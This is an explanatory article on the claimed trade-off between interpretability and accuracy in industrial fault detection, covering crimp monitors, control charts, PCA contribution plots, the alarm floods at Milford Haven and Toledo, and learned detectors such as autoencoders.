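# The trade-off between interpretability and accuracy in industrial fault detection, and whether it is real

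## What is a fault detector, and what would make one interpretable?

Fault detection means deciding from sensor data whether a machine, process or product has departed from acceptable behaviour. Factories and process plants use two broad kinds of detector. A conventional monitor applies limits, hand-written rules or classical statistics. A learned detector, such as a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) or a neural network, applies a decision rule that machine learning has fitted to past data. Engineers can usually understand how a conventional monitor reaches a decision. Learned detectors are often more accurate but much harder to follow, and many writers treat this as a trade-off: a plant must give up some accuracy to get a detector that its staff can understand.

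Wire crimping is a small example that uses both kinds of detector. A crimping press bends the metal flanks of a terminal around the bare end of a wire and squeezes until the two hold together without solder. Car wiring harnesses and control cabinets depend on such joints. A good joint has the right height and withstands a certain pull, but measuring both destroys the joint, so a factory can measure only a sample. For every other joint, it has indirect evidence from the force on the press during the stroke, which traces a characteristic curve.

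*Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of using that curve. The first, a commercial monitor, measures the area under three stretches of the curve, compares each area with that of a reference curve, and rejects the joint if any area falls outside limits set by an expert. The operator can see at once which stretch was out of bounds. The second, a learned detector, is a random forest of 150 trees. It takes in 500 force readings per joint, and its trees vote on whether the joint is good, has missing strands, or has insulation caught in the crimp.

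Fault detection separates good joints from bad ones. Fault diagnosis also identifies the type of fault, its location and its cause. The forest correctly classified 314 of 324 test joints as good or bad, but it assigned the wrong fault to three of the joints it correctly rejected. Even a correct label of "strands missing" doesn't identify the root cause, the physical event that started the fault. A stripping blade may have cut too deep, or the weight of the cable reel may have squashed the wire out of round before it reached the blade. Neither event happens at the press, where the only sensor is. Maged, Haridy and Shen (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, make the same distinction for a computer-controlled machine tool. A temperature reading can reveal that the tool head is overheating, but someone still has to find out whether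 the cause is the thermostat, the coolant or a clogged nozzle.

### Counting the errors

A detector can raise a false alarm, which is an alarm on a good part, or it can let a faulty part through, which is a missed fault. The crimping test had 161 good joints, of which the forest flagged 6, and 163 faulty ones, of which it passed 4. (Hofmann and colleagues treat "good" as the positive class, so their "false positives" are missed faults. Anyone comparing papers has to check this each time.) The usual measures follow from those counts:

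- Recall is the share of faults that the detector catches, here 159 of 163, or 97.5%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of good parts that it flags, here 6 of 161, or 3.7%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 159 of 165, or 96.4%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.97. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector cannot earn a high F1 score by doing well on only one of them.

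Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 96.9% for detection alone. People quote this measure most readily, but it is badly misleading when faults are rare. In the crimping test, the researchers made half of the joints faulty by cutting strands by hand and stripping wires to the wrong length. No working production line has such a high fault rate.

Suppose instead that a line makes 100,000 joints and that one in 1,000 is faulty. Give it a detector with roughly the forest's error rates, one that catches 98% of faults and wrongly flags 4% of good parts. It finds 98 of the 100 bad joints. It also flags 3,996 of the 99,900 good ones. That makes 4,094 alarms, 98 of them right, or about one true alarm in 42. Accuracy barely registers the problem:

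| Same detector (98% of faults caught, 4% of good parts flagged) | Half of parts faulty | One part in 1,000 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Recall | 98% | 98% |
| Precision | 96.1% | 2.4% |
| F1 score | 0.97 | 0.05 |

A detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.9% accuracy on the same line, and would catch nothing.

If *p* is the share of parts that are faulty, *r* the recall and *a* the false alarm rate, then precision equals *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *a*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, the false alarm rate largely determines precision. If one part in 1,000 is faulty, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 4% to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be right. Whether one true alarm in 42 is tolerable depends on what a false alarm costs. On a crimping press it wastes a terminal and a bit of wire, while at a chemical plant it may trigger a shutdown.

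Recall also has a weakness, because it depends on how severe the faults in the test are. All four joints that the forest missed had only slight defects, and the existing commercial monitor missed them too. The same forest would have had a lower recall on a test with more of these borderline joints.

### A plant that exists only in software

Researchers can't break a working chemical plant hundreds of times to collect examples of faults, so they use a simulated one. Most fault detectors meant for process plants are tested on the Tennessee Eastman Process, which Downs and Vogel published in 1993. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling, 2025) describes the plant as having five main units: a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a vapour-liquid separator and a stripper. Eight chemicals, labelled A to H, move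 through them, and G and H are the products. A detector has 52 variables. Twenty-two are continuous measurements such as reactor temperature and pressure, 19 are chemical analyses that arrive every six or fifteen minutes, and 11 are the flows and valves that the control system adjusts. The simulator can introduce 20 kinds of disturbance, from a sudden change in the composition of a feed to random variation in the reaction itself. Unreacted vapour flows back from the separator to the reactor, so a fault in one unit can affect sensor readings far away from it. Researchers know exactly which fault occurred and when, but a high score is direct evidence only about 20 programmed disturbances in one set of equations, and indirect evidence about a real plant.

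### Reading a model, or explaining it afterwards

A model is interpretable by design when a qualified person can read and check its structure. A model that sets an upper and a lower limit on each of three areas is clearly interpretable in this sense, and so is a decision tree with a handful of branches. A black box is a model that a person cannot follow from input to output, even with full access to it. The crimping forest is a black box. Each test in it is simple (whether the force at one point is above a set value), but a tree may apply up to 20 tests in a row, and there are 150 trees. Breiman (2001), who named random forests, called tracing the votes of 100 trees "a Herculean task" and gave forests an F for interpretability.

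Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also counts formulas that companies keep secret as black boxes. Secrecy is a separate problem that a vendor can fix by publishing the formula. Publishing all 150 trees would not make the forest any easier to follow.

No single test of readability works everywhere. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its field, which make it easier for people to understand. They write the training problem as a search for the model that minimises

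average error on the data + *C* × interpretability penalty,

subject to any hard constraints. The penalty might be the number of branches in a tree. A hard constraint might be that the alarm score can only go up as the temperature goes up. The number *C* sets how much error the user will accept in return for a simpler model.

Whether a detector is interpretable also depends on its input data. Rudin and colleagues distinguish tabular data, in which each variable means something by itself, from raw data such as images, sound and time series. A crimp curve can supply either kind. An engineer can reason about the area under the compression stretch, but reading number 212 of 500 means almost nothing alone. An operator could easily read the diagram of a short decision tree over 500 such readings and still learn very little from it.

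The alternative is to keep the black box and add a post hoc explanation, an account of its decision that a separate method computes after training. In fault detection, the common kind is an attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the decision. For the crimping forest, that means 500 numbers per joint. Such an explanation can be wrong about the model, so people need to consider its faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model computes. This concern doesn't apply to a model that people can read directly.

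Rudin cautions that an "explanation" in this literature describes how a model works, and that people easily mistake it for a description of how the world works. A perfectly faithful attribution for a rejected joint would identify the force readings that led the model to reject it, but would contain no information about the blade.

Maged and colleagues say that post hoc methods are the more common choice in fault detection, and they take this as a sign that the field prefers performance to interpretability. Their interpretation assumes that the trade-off exists. If a readable model would have done equally well, researchers gained no performance by choosing a black box.

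How much any of this matters depends on who needs to understand the detector. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, note that researchers usually distinguish developers, theorists, ethicists and users. On a factory floor, "users" is too broad a category. An operator has to decide within moments whether to stop the press, and wants to know which part of the curve looks wrong. A maintenance engineer wants the root cause, so the explanation needs to point to a component, and the arithmetic behind the alarm is of little interest. A safety assessor may have to approve the detector before it runs, which means judging how it will behave on inputs nobody has seen yet. Explanations of individual alarms help little with that. The model's developer wants to know why it erred, and in particular whether it relies on an accidental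 pattern in the training data. A sparse decision tree could serve the assessor and the developer well without showing the maintenance engineer which component is at fault.

### Three claims that share a name

People who say that accuracy trades off against interpretability may mean any of the following, in rising order of strength:

(a) The most accurate models in use happen to be opaque.

(b) On a given task, no interpretable model is as accurate as the best black box.

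(c) This must be so, because high accuracy requires opacity.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A survey of current practice could establish that the leading models are opaque, but not whether anyone had seriously tried to build an interpretable rival. To show that no interpretable model can keep up on some task, researchers have to compare both kinds of model on the same data, with equal effort put into each. This comparison measures the accuracy gap, which is the difference in detection performance between the best black box and the best interpretable model on that task. The claim that the trade-off is necessary is a matter for theory, but a single tie in a fair comparison would refute its strict form.

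Writers easily confuse these claims. Hofmann and colleagues call the trade-off "fundamental", but they compare hand-set limits with learned models. That comparison changes two things at once, because the limits are both readable and set without machine learning. It leaves out models that are both learned and readable, such as a small decision tree fitted to the same force curves.

The claim that the trade-off is necessary has some mathematical basis. The best readable model cannot fit the training data better than the best model of any kind, because restricting a search cannot improve the best result it can find. But the readable model can fit equally well, and a detector has to work on new data, where a simpler model sometimes does better because it has picked up less noise.

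The best-known version of the trade-off claim is a chart from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. On 10 August 2016 DARPA invited bids for a programme on explainable AI. Its call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016), asserts an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, and cites deep learning as accurate but hard to explain and decision trees as the reverse. The next day the programme manager presented the chart to prospective bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). It places familiar methods on axes of prediction accuracy and explainability, including neural networks, random forests, support vector machines and decision trees.

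The chart plotted no data. The names on it were not placed by experiment, neither axis had a scale, and the slide was labelled "notional". Rudin, who calls the necessary trade-off a myth, points out the same defects. The 2016 call said there "is" a tension, but by 2019 the programme's wording had softened. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha reprinted the chart as "a notional graph" and wrote that there "seems to be" a tension. Later readers also tend to forget the chart's purpose. Its heading was "Learning Techniques (today)", and in the text beside it DARPA asked for new techniques that would be more explainable and still perform well. DARPA paid for that work, so it probably did not believe that accuracy requires opacity.

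Similar charts followed, and Herm and colleagues merged a number of them into one ordering. It runs from deep neural networks, the most accurate and opaque, through ensembles (such as random forests), support vector machines and decision trees to linear regression. The charts agreed closely, but they were subjective, and nobody had validated them on real data or with the people who use the models. When Herm and colleagues asked users to rate the models, the trade-off was much less gradual than the smooth curve in the charts.

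Unlike the picture, an earlier version of the claim came with data. Breiman wrote in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict" in prediction, and compared single decision trees with random forests on ten data sets. The forests made fewer errors on all ten, but the size of their advantage varied widely: the error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter-recognition task, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes data set. This is evidence that forests are more accurate than single trees. It is weaker evidence that black boxes are more accurate than readable models in general, because the only readable models tested were trees grown by one method from 1984, and none of the ten tasks involved monitoring an industrial plant.

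*Improving Explanations* (April 2026) calls the existence of the trade-off "contentious in the literature". It reports that one reason critics give is the lack of an objective measure of interpretability, so the interpretability axis of the famous trade-off chart still has no unit.

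## Why are rules and statistical monitors easy to read and easy to break?

The charts that rank models by accuracy and explainability leave out the detectors that a learned model would usually replace. These conventional monitors range from a single limit on one sensor to statistics that combine every sensor in a plant. An engineer with enough time could check any of them by hand. Their well-known failures are closely tied to this readability, because a readable monitor contains few numbers, and somebody chose those numbers for conditions that may no longer hold.

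### Limits and control charts

The simplest monitor is a fixed limit. If the liquid in a drum rises above a set level, an alarm sounds, and anyone who can see the gauge can confirm that the level is too high. An engineer sets the limit based on experience or on what the equipment can withstand.

A control chart takes its limits from data instead. For the standard version, named after the American statistician Walter Shewhart, an engineer records a quantity while the process runs well, then draws a line at its mean and limits three standard deviations above and below it. *What are Control Charts?*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that if the readings follow a normal distribution, chance alone puts 0.27% of them outside the limits, so a reading there probably has a cause worth looking for. Three standard deviations is a convention, and the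 right figure depends on how many false alarms management will accept.

The false alarm rate also depends on how the data are distributed. For counts of rare events that average 0.8 per sample, NIST gives a 0.9% chance of a false alarm at the upper limit, nine times the intended 0.1%.

A Shewhart chart tests each reading by itself, which makes it slow to detect a small, lasting shift. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds the small deviations together. If *z* is the latest reading, measured in standard deviations from the mean, the chart updates a running total *C*:

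new *C* = the larger of 0 and (old *C* + *z* − *k*)

The monitor raises an alarm when the running total *C* passes a threshold *h*. A second total does the same for downward shifts. Subtracting the allowance *k* at each reading keeps the total near zero while the process is healthy. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) give the best *k* as half the shift the engineer wants to detect, which is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. A shift of that size adds about 0.5 per reading, so the total reaches a threshold of 5 after roughly ten readings.

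The usual measure of a chart's performance is its average run length, the average number of readings before it raises an alarm. This should be long when nothing is wrong and short when there is a fault. *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, from the statistical software maker JMP, compares the two charts. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the same average run length of 465 when nothing is wrong, for a CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

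| Lasting shift in the mean | Shewhart chart, readings to alarm | CUSUM, readings to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (the alarm is false) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10.4 |

The CUSUM is better in every row, and anyone can redo the sum by hand. But it is slightly harder to read because it can raise an alarm when no single reading looks unusual, so an operator who checks the current value may find nothing wrong.

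### Rules written by experts

Some changes show up as a pattern even when no point crosses a limit. NIST gives the example of 30 points that all lie inside the limits, the first 25 above the centre line and the last 5 below it. An engineer can write a rule for that pattern and many others.

An expert system is a program that stores many if-then rules and chains them together as a human specialist would. For example, a rule might say that if the reactor temperature is rising while the coolant valve is fully open, the coolant supply has probably failed. Ji and Sun (2022), in *A Review on Data-Driven Process Monitoring Methods*, identify expert systems as the typical early use of AI in process monitoring. Engineers can inspect the rules behind a conclusion, and the rules can identify a probable cause, which a limit can't do. But they cover only the faults that the specialist thought of, and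 a new pump or a changed recipe can make a rule false without anyone noticing.

### Two sensors and one statistic

A fault can leave every sensor inside its own limits. Suppose two thermometers sit close together on a pipe, and their readings, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of 0.9. If both read 2, the pipe is somewhat warmer than usual. If one reads 2 and the other −2, something is wrong, because working thermometers that close together almost never disagree that much. Separate Shewhart charts for the two thermometers would not raise an alarm in either case, since every reading is within the limits of ±3.

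Principal component analysis (PCA) deals with this by finding the directions in which healthy readings vary together. Engineers brought it into process monitoring in the early 1990s, according to the review *Bridging the Gap in Chemical Process Monitoring* (2025). A 2008 conference paper by Alcala and Qin, *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, sets out the procedure:

1. Record all *n* sensors during normal running, and rescale each to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
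2. Compute the covariance matrix of the readings and find its eigenvectors. These are the principal components, a set of perpendicular directions. The eigenvalue λ of each component is the variance of the healthy data along it.
3. Keep the *l* components with the largest variance, and treat the rest as residual.
4. For each new reading *x*, compute its score *t* on each kept component (its coordinate in that direction) and its reconstruction *x̂*, the nearest point that the kept components can represent.

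Two statistics then summarise the reading:

Hotelling's *T*² = *t*₁²/λ₁ + … + *t*ₗ²/λₗ

squared prediction error (SPE) = (*x*₁ − *x̂*₁)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *x̂*ₙ)²

*T*² measures how far a reading is from the centre of normal operation, with each direction scaled by how much the plant normally varies along it. SPE measures the part of the reading that the kept components don't capture, so it grows when the usual relations between sensors no longer hold.

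For the two thermometers, the first component is the direction in which both readings rise together, with variance 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The second is the direction in which they move apart, with variance 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If an engineer keeps both components, the reading (2, 2) has a squared score of 8 on the first and 0 on the second, so *T*² is 8 ÷ 1.9, or about 4.2. The reading (2, −2) has a squared score of 0 on the first and 8 on the second, so *T*² is 8 ÷ 0.1 = 80. Only 1% of healthy readings exceed the 99% limit of 9.2, which (2, 2) falls well below and (2, −2) far exceeds.

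Engineers normally discard the minor components and use SPE to measure deviations along them. With only the first component kept, the reading (2, −2) has a *T*² of 0 and an SPE of 8. If θ₁ is the sum of the discarded variances and θ₂ the sum of their squares, the limit on SPE is θ₂/θ₁ times the chi-squared value with θ₁²/θ₂ degrees of freedom. Here that is 0.1 × 6.63, or 0.66.

Operators can therefore watch two numbers instead of dozens of charts. A high *T*² with a low SPE suggests that the plant has moved away from its usual operating point but that the sensor readings still relate to each other in the usual way. A high SPE suggests that those relationships have changed.

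### Which sensor is wrong?

The operator then needs to know which sensor caused the alarm. The traditional tool for this is a contribution plot, a bar chart that divides the statistic among the sensors. For SPE, the bar for sensor *i* is (*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)². This attribution is exact because the bars add up to the SPE.

With one component kept, the reconstruction of both thermometers is the average of their two readings. For the reading (2.5, 0), in which the second thermometer is exactly at its normal mean, the reconstruction is (1.25, 1.25). Each sensor differs from it by 1.25 and gets a bar of 1.56. The two bars are equal for every possible reading, since two numbers are always equally far from their average. The SPE of 3.1 is well over its limit, but the plot does not help identify the faulty sensor. Engineers call this spreading of a fault across healthy sensors "smearing".

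Some of the ambiguity is real, because two readings aren't enough to tell whether the first thermometer reads too high or the pipe is hot and the second has stuck. But with more sensors, a contribution plot can give a healthy sensor the tallest bar instead of showing a tie. Alcala and Qin proved that this can happen even when only one sensor is faulty and the fault is very large. Suppose there are three sensors and one discarded component that weights them ⅔, ⅔ and ⅓. If the third sensor is off by an amount *f* and the other two sit at their means, the bars are 4*f*²/81, 4*f*²/81 and *f*²/81. Each healthy sensor's bar is four times as tall as the faulty one's, however large the fault, because *f*² multiplies all three.

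Their remedy is to measure how far the SPE would fall if the operator replaced one sensor's reading with the best-fitting value. They proved that when a single sensor has a large fault, no healthy sensor can score higher than the faulty one on this measure. Ties are still possible, and in the three-sensor example all three score *f*²/9. The measure did help in their simulation of six sensors and 2,000 random single-sensor faults. Among the faults that SPE detected, the ordinary bars pointed to the right sensor 78.3% of the time and the corrected ones 90.9%.

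In *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (2013), Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues traced smearing to the way PCA works. PCA compresses all the readings into a few components and then expands them again, which mixes faulty values into the reconstruction of healthy ones. Smearing therefore affects every common way of computing contributions. It tends to be worse between strongly correlated sensors, which are the reason for using PCA, and it changes with the number of components kept. When two sensors failed at once in their simulation, the ordinary SPE bars identified the faulty sensors correctly in at most 7% of cases. Looking for the sensors furthest from their own means worked better. Contributions beat this crude method only for small faults in one sensor, and Van den Kerkhof and colleagues advise engineers to use them only when the components have a sound physical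 meaning.

The components in a PCA monitor often have no clear meaning, because each is a weighted sum of all the sensors, which on the Tennessee Eastman Process can mean 52 weights. Sparse PCA sets some of the weights to zero to make the components easier to interpret. People can inspect every step of an ordinary PCA monitor, but calling it interpretable by design overstates how easy it is to understand once there are more than a handful of sensors.

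Sensor faults are also easier to diagnose than process faults. Ji and Sun point out that a process fault spreads quickly as material and heat move through the plant, so the sensor with the largest contribution may be recording a consequence of the fault. An engineer still has to trace the fault back to its root cause, and the control system may have changed the relations between variables in the meantime.

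### A reference curve on a crimping press

Commercial crimp-force monitors avoid this kind of smearing because each number they use comes from one part of the press stroke. Hofmann and colleagues divide the stroke into four phases (centring, rolling in, compression and springback), and different defects affect different phases. An operator who sees low force during compression can reasonably suspect that the joint has too little wire.

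Before using a reference curve, an engineer confirms with destructive tests that it represents a good joint. Some makers compare the peak force or the slope instead of the areas. Either way, the settings need frequent recalibration, because the reference comes from a small number of joints, and good joints vary with the batch of material, the surroundings and the way people handle the wire. Tight tolerances cause false alarms over harmless variation, but widening them lets slight defects pass.

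Hofmann and colleagues tested one wire with 16 strands and another with 12. One missing strand removes about 6% of the copper from the first and 8% from the second, so a single set of tolerances is unlikely to suit both. The area under a stretch of the force curve also doesn't capture the curve's shape, so too much force early on can cancel out too little later and leave the total looking normal.

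Hofmann and colleagues were arguing for a learned replacement, so they had reason to stress these weaknesses, but the underlying difficulty is hard to dispute. An engineer comparing three areas has very few settings to adjust, and none of them can separate a slightly bad joint from a slightly unusual good one with the same areas.

### How the settings go out of date

Readings drift as equipment ages. If the second thermometer on the pipe starts to read one standard deviation too high, the false alarm rate on its own Shewhart chart rises from 0.27% to about 2.3%, which a plant could tolerate. On the SPE monitor with one component kept, the rate rises from 1% to about 37%. The SPE monitor caught the reading (2, −2) because it detects small disagreements between the thermometers, but this sensitivity also makes it prone to false alarms when one of them drifts.

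Refitting the monitor to recent data is the obvious fix, but those data may contain the early stages of a fault. Ji and Sun explain that a monitor will raise many false alarms if its training data leave out some normal variation, and will treat a disturbance as normal if the data include it unnoticed. They consider defining normal operation one of the most important and time-consuming parts of building a monitor for a real plant.

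Plants also change their operating point on purpose, for example when product prices change or the government tightens emission rules. If the pipe now runs hotter and both thermometers read 4, *T*² with both components kept is 16.8, well over the limit of 9.2, although nothing is wrong. Pooling data from the old and new conditions produces an average state in which the plant may never run. An engineer can build a separate model for each condition, but none will fit a condition the plant has not yet tried, or the hours it spends moving between conditions.

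PCA also assumes that sensor readings are linearly related, but many physical relations are curved. In turbulent flow, the pressure drop along a pipe rises roughly with the square of the flow. A straight line approximates this well near the normal flow. When the flow rises by 20%, the line predicts a 40% rise in pressure drop, and the true rise is 44%. At half the normal flow, the same line predicts no pressure drop, but the true drop is a quarter of normal, so a monitor built on that line would raise an alarm on a healthy pipe.

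Kernel PCA handles curved relationships between variables by first mapping the readings into a space with many more dimensions, where straight-line methods may work. In *Learnable Faster Kernel-PCA for Nonlinear Fault Detection*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2021) object that engineers choose the mapping largely by trial and error, and that the monitor needs all its training data to assess each new reading. Their replacement uses a neural network. Another variant, dynamic PCA, adds earlier readings as extra columns so that the model can represent change over time. With two earlier readings for each of the 52 Tennessee Eastman variables, a component becomes a weighted sum of 156 numbers. *Bridging the Gap in Chemical Process Monitoring* notes that this growth in dimensions restricts both kernel and dynamic PCA in large plants.

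It also makes them much harder to read. The trade-off between robustness and readability therefore appears even among conventional monitors, without neural networks. Whether a neural network would detect more faults is a separate question.

Published tests rarely show how quickly a monitor goes out of date. Ji and Sun found that only 12% of process-monitoring studies from the previous five years used a real industrial process. Most of the others used simulations, which generally run under one ideal operating condition, with no change of operating point and no ageing equipment. A monitor can therefore score well on such a simulation and still need constant attention in a plant.

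### Alarm floods

A plant can also have too many limits. If each of the 52 Tennessee Eastman variables had its own Shewhart chart, and the variables fluctuated independently, 13% of scans of a healthy plant would produce at least one false alarm. With 1,000 such charts and one scan a minute, an operator would get about 27 false alarms every ten minutes. Engineers can prevent this by moving the limits further out, but each chart then takes longer to detect a fault.

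Wider limits don't help when something really goes wrong, because one disturbance can push many readings over their limits within minutes. The standard example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists among the failings a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. The screens gave no overview of the process, and the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

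Guidance now defines alarm floods by numerical thresholds. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines a flood as more alarms than an operator can manage, for example over ten in ten minutes, and says it ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The automation company Emerson lists typical targets for one operator: an average of one or two alarms every ten minutes, fewer than 12 an hour, and less than 1% of the time in flood. The main documents are ISA 18.2, from the International Society of Automation, the international standard IEC 62682, and publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA). They are consistent with one another, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024), which reported a new edition of EEMUA 191. The current British edition of the IEC standard dates from January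 2023, according to BSI's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2023).

A similar accident happened on 20 September 2022, when a release of naphtha, a flammable liquid, caught fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, and killed two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the alarm log in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) and found that one control-room console received 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours up to the fire, about one every 12 seconds.

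| Measure, for one operator's console | Typical target | Toledo, 20 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per hour | Fewer than 12 | 254.5 |
| Share of ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Below 1% | 68.75% |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | At least 281 |

The day before, the same console had averaged 9.5 alarms an hour.

The refinery already used several standard remedies. It ranked alarms by priority, changed some limits according to the state of the equipment, and let operators "shelve" an alarm, which hides it for a time. That evening an operator shelved two high-level alarms on a tower that was filling with naphtha. The liquid then reached a drum that should have held only fuel gas. At 6:10 p.m. the drum's own high-level alarm sounded, displayed in the colour for high priority. The control room radioed the workers outside at 6:17 p.m., after 55 alarms in seven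 minutes.

Each of those alarms was easy to read because it referred to one measurement and one limit. But the operators needed to know where the liquid was coming from, and they could not work that out from any single alarm. At 5:41 p.m. one of them had opened a valve that sent naphtha towards the fuel-gas system. The CSB concluded that if the operators had recognised this and closed the valve, they could have prevented the fire or made it less severe.

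The usual target could not have given much warning either. ISA 18.2 recommends measuring the time in flood over at least 30 days, and 1% of a month is 7.2 hours, so one terrible shift can still meet the target. In EEMUA 191's short-term bands for the period after an upset, 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes is "hard to cope with", and above 100 the operator will very likely stop using the alarm system. The CSB asked the International Society of Automation to add targets for single floods to its standard. It also made recommendations to the Ohio Refining Company, which has since told the CSB that it has adopted the EEMUA guidance at Toledo and now measures alarm floods daily as well as monthly.

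## What do learned detectors gain, and why are they hard to read?

The operators at Toledo had to combine dozens of separate alarms in their heads. A learned detector takes in many measurements at once, often over a stretch of time, and reduces them to a single score or label. Most designs reconstruct the current readings, forecast the next ones, or assign the readings to a known type of fault.

### Reconstructing a healthy reading

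An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input through a bottleneck. Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Record the plant during normal running and cut the record into windows. A window might hold 30 consecutive readings from 21 sensors, which makes 630 numbers.
2. Train the first half of the network to compress each window into a few numbers, and the second half to rebuild the window from them.
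3. Run the network on new data. Because it has practised only on healthy windows, it should rebuild those well and unusual ones badly. The average squared difference between the window and its copy is the score.
4. Raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

PCA monitors follow the same steps, but they can represent only straight-line relations between sensors, while an autoencoder can represent curved ones. In the earlier pipe example, the pressure drop rises with the square of the flow, with both scaled to equal 1 in normal running. At half the normal flow, the linear monitor predicts no pressure drop, so the healthy reading (0.5, 0.25) is off its line. If the pressure sensor fails and shows zero, the reading (0.5, 0) is exactly on the line. The linear monitor's SPE is therefore higher for the healthy pipe than for the broken sensor. *T*² can't separate the two either, because both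 readings are far from the normal operating point.

An ideal autoencoder with one number in its bottleneck would store the flow and rebuild the pair as (flow, flow²). It would reproduce the healthy reading perfectly. The closest it could come to the broken one is about (0.39, 0.15), with a summed squared error of 0.035, so a tight threshold would catch the fault. This only works if the training data include operation at low flow, because training doesn't force the network to follow the right curve where it had no data.

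Autoencoders are attractive mainly because they need no examples of faults. Chemical plants record most of their data during normal running, as Hartung and colleagues point out, and a detector trained on those data can react to a fault that nobody has seen before. Someone still has to choose the alarm threshold, though. Wen and Chen (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, set it so that 5% of the training windows would exceed it. That is reasonable for comparing models, but on a healthy plant that produces one window a minute, it would mean about 72 false alarms a day.

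### Forecasting the next reading

A forecaster predicts the next sensor reading from recent ones, and its score is the difference between the predicted and actual readings. It also needs only normal data, but the data must be in time order and have no long gaps.

Learned detectors can adjust the expected value to the situation. In a batch reactor that heats from 20 °C to 90 °C over an hour, 80 °C is normal near the end but alarming after ten minutes. A fixed limit has to allow it at both times. Dynamic PCA can also use earlier readings, but it models only linear relationships. A recurrent neural network carries a summary of the past from each step to the next. The most common version, long short-term memory (LSTM), adds gates that control what the summary keeps and drops, so an event from hours ago can still affect the forecast.

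Forecasting models are often poor at catching faults that show up only over time, such as a sensor stuck at a plausible value, though they ought to be good at it. Wen and Chen added ten kinds of artificial fault to the electricity readings of 12 building meters and scored several forecasting models on them. The models detected spikes and sudden drops fairly easily, but all of them did poorly on stuck readings, flat lines, delayed responses and distorted seasonal patterns.

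*Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) also reports that, on industrial data, a forecaster's error peaks at the boundaries of an anomaly. One likely reason is that the faulty readings become part of the recent history the forecaster uses to make predictions. If a thermometer sticks at 70 °C, that history soon fills with readings of 70, and the forecaster predicts another 70. The alarm may then clear while the thermometer is still stuck.

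### Recognising a known fault

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled "normal" or with the name of a fault. In a random forest, each tree trains on a different part of the data, and the trees then vote on the label. A convolutional network slides short patterns along the signal, records how well each one matches at each point, and combines the matches in later layers. Recurrent networks can also classify if their last step produces a label instead of a forecast.

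Unlike an autoencoder or a forecaster, a classifier can name the fault. It can also use any difference that separates the labelled groups, including differences too slight or too scattered for a limit on one quantity to catch. In *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used machine vibration to sort cutting tools into three stages of wear. For each pass of the tool, they took 50,000 vibration readings in each of three directions and summarised them in 84 quantities. A recurrent network needed only ten of these quantities to reach an F1 score of 98.4%, averaged over the three stages. This approach can work even if a worn tool vibrates no more than a sharp one, provided the vibration differs in some other way.

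Learned detectors need a supply of labelled faults, which well-run plants don't have. Ahang, Charter and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Condition Monitoring of Industrial Plants*, describe an early convolutional network that detected 88% of faulty samples on the Tennessee Eastman Process, and note that it relied heavily on past fault data. That process is simulated, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like, but some of the worst faults at a real plant have never happened and so left no data to train on.

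A new kind of fault is a particular problem because an ordinary classifier divides 100% of its confidence among the classes it was trained on. It has to label the new fault as a known one or as "normal", and it may do so with high confidence.

Some designs try to get the benefits of a classifier without labelled data. One-class methods train a network to map healthy data into a small sphere, then score new data by its distance from that sphere. Another approach is to generate artificial anomalies and train a classifier to tell them from healthy data. This works better the more closely real faults resemble the artificial ones.

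### Where the opacity comes from

The commercial crimp monitor has only six limits. The small autoencoder that Wen and Chen tested takes up 13.8 kilobytes, which is tiny for a neural network but enough for about 3,500 numbers at four bytes each.

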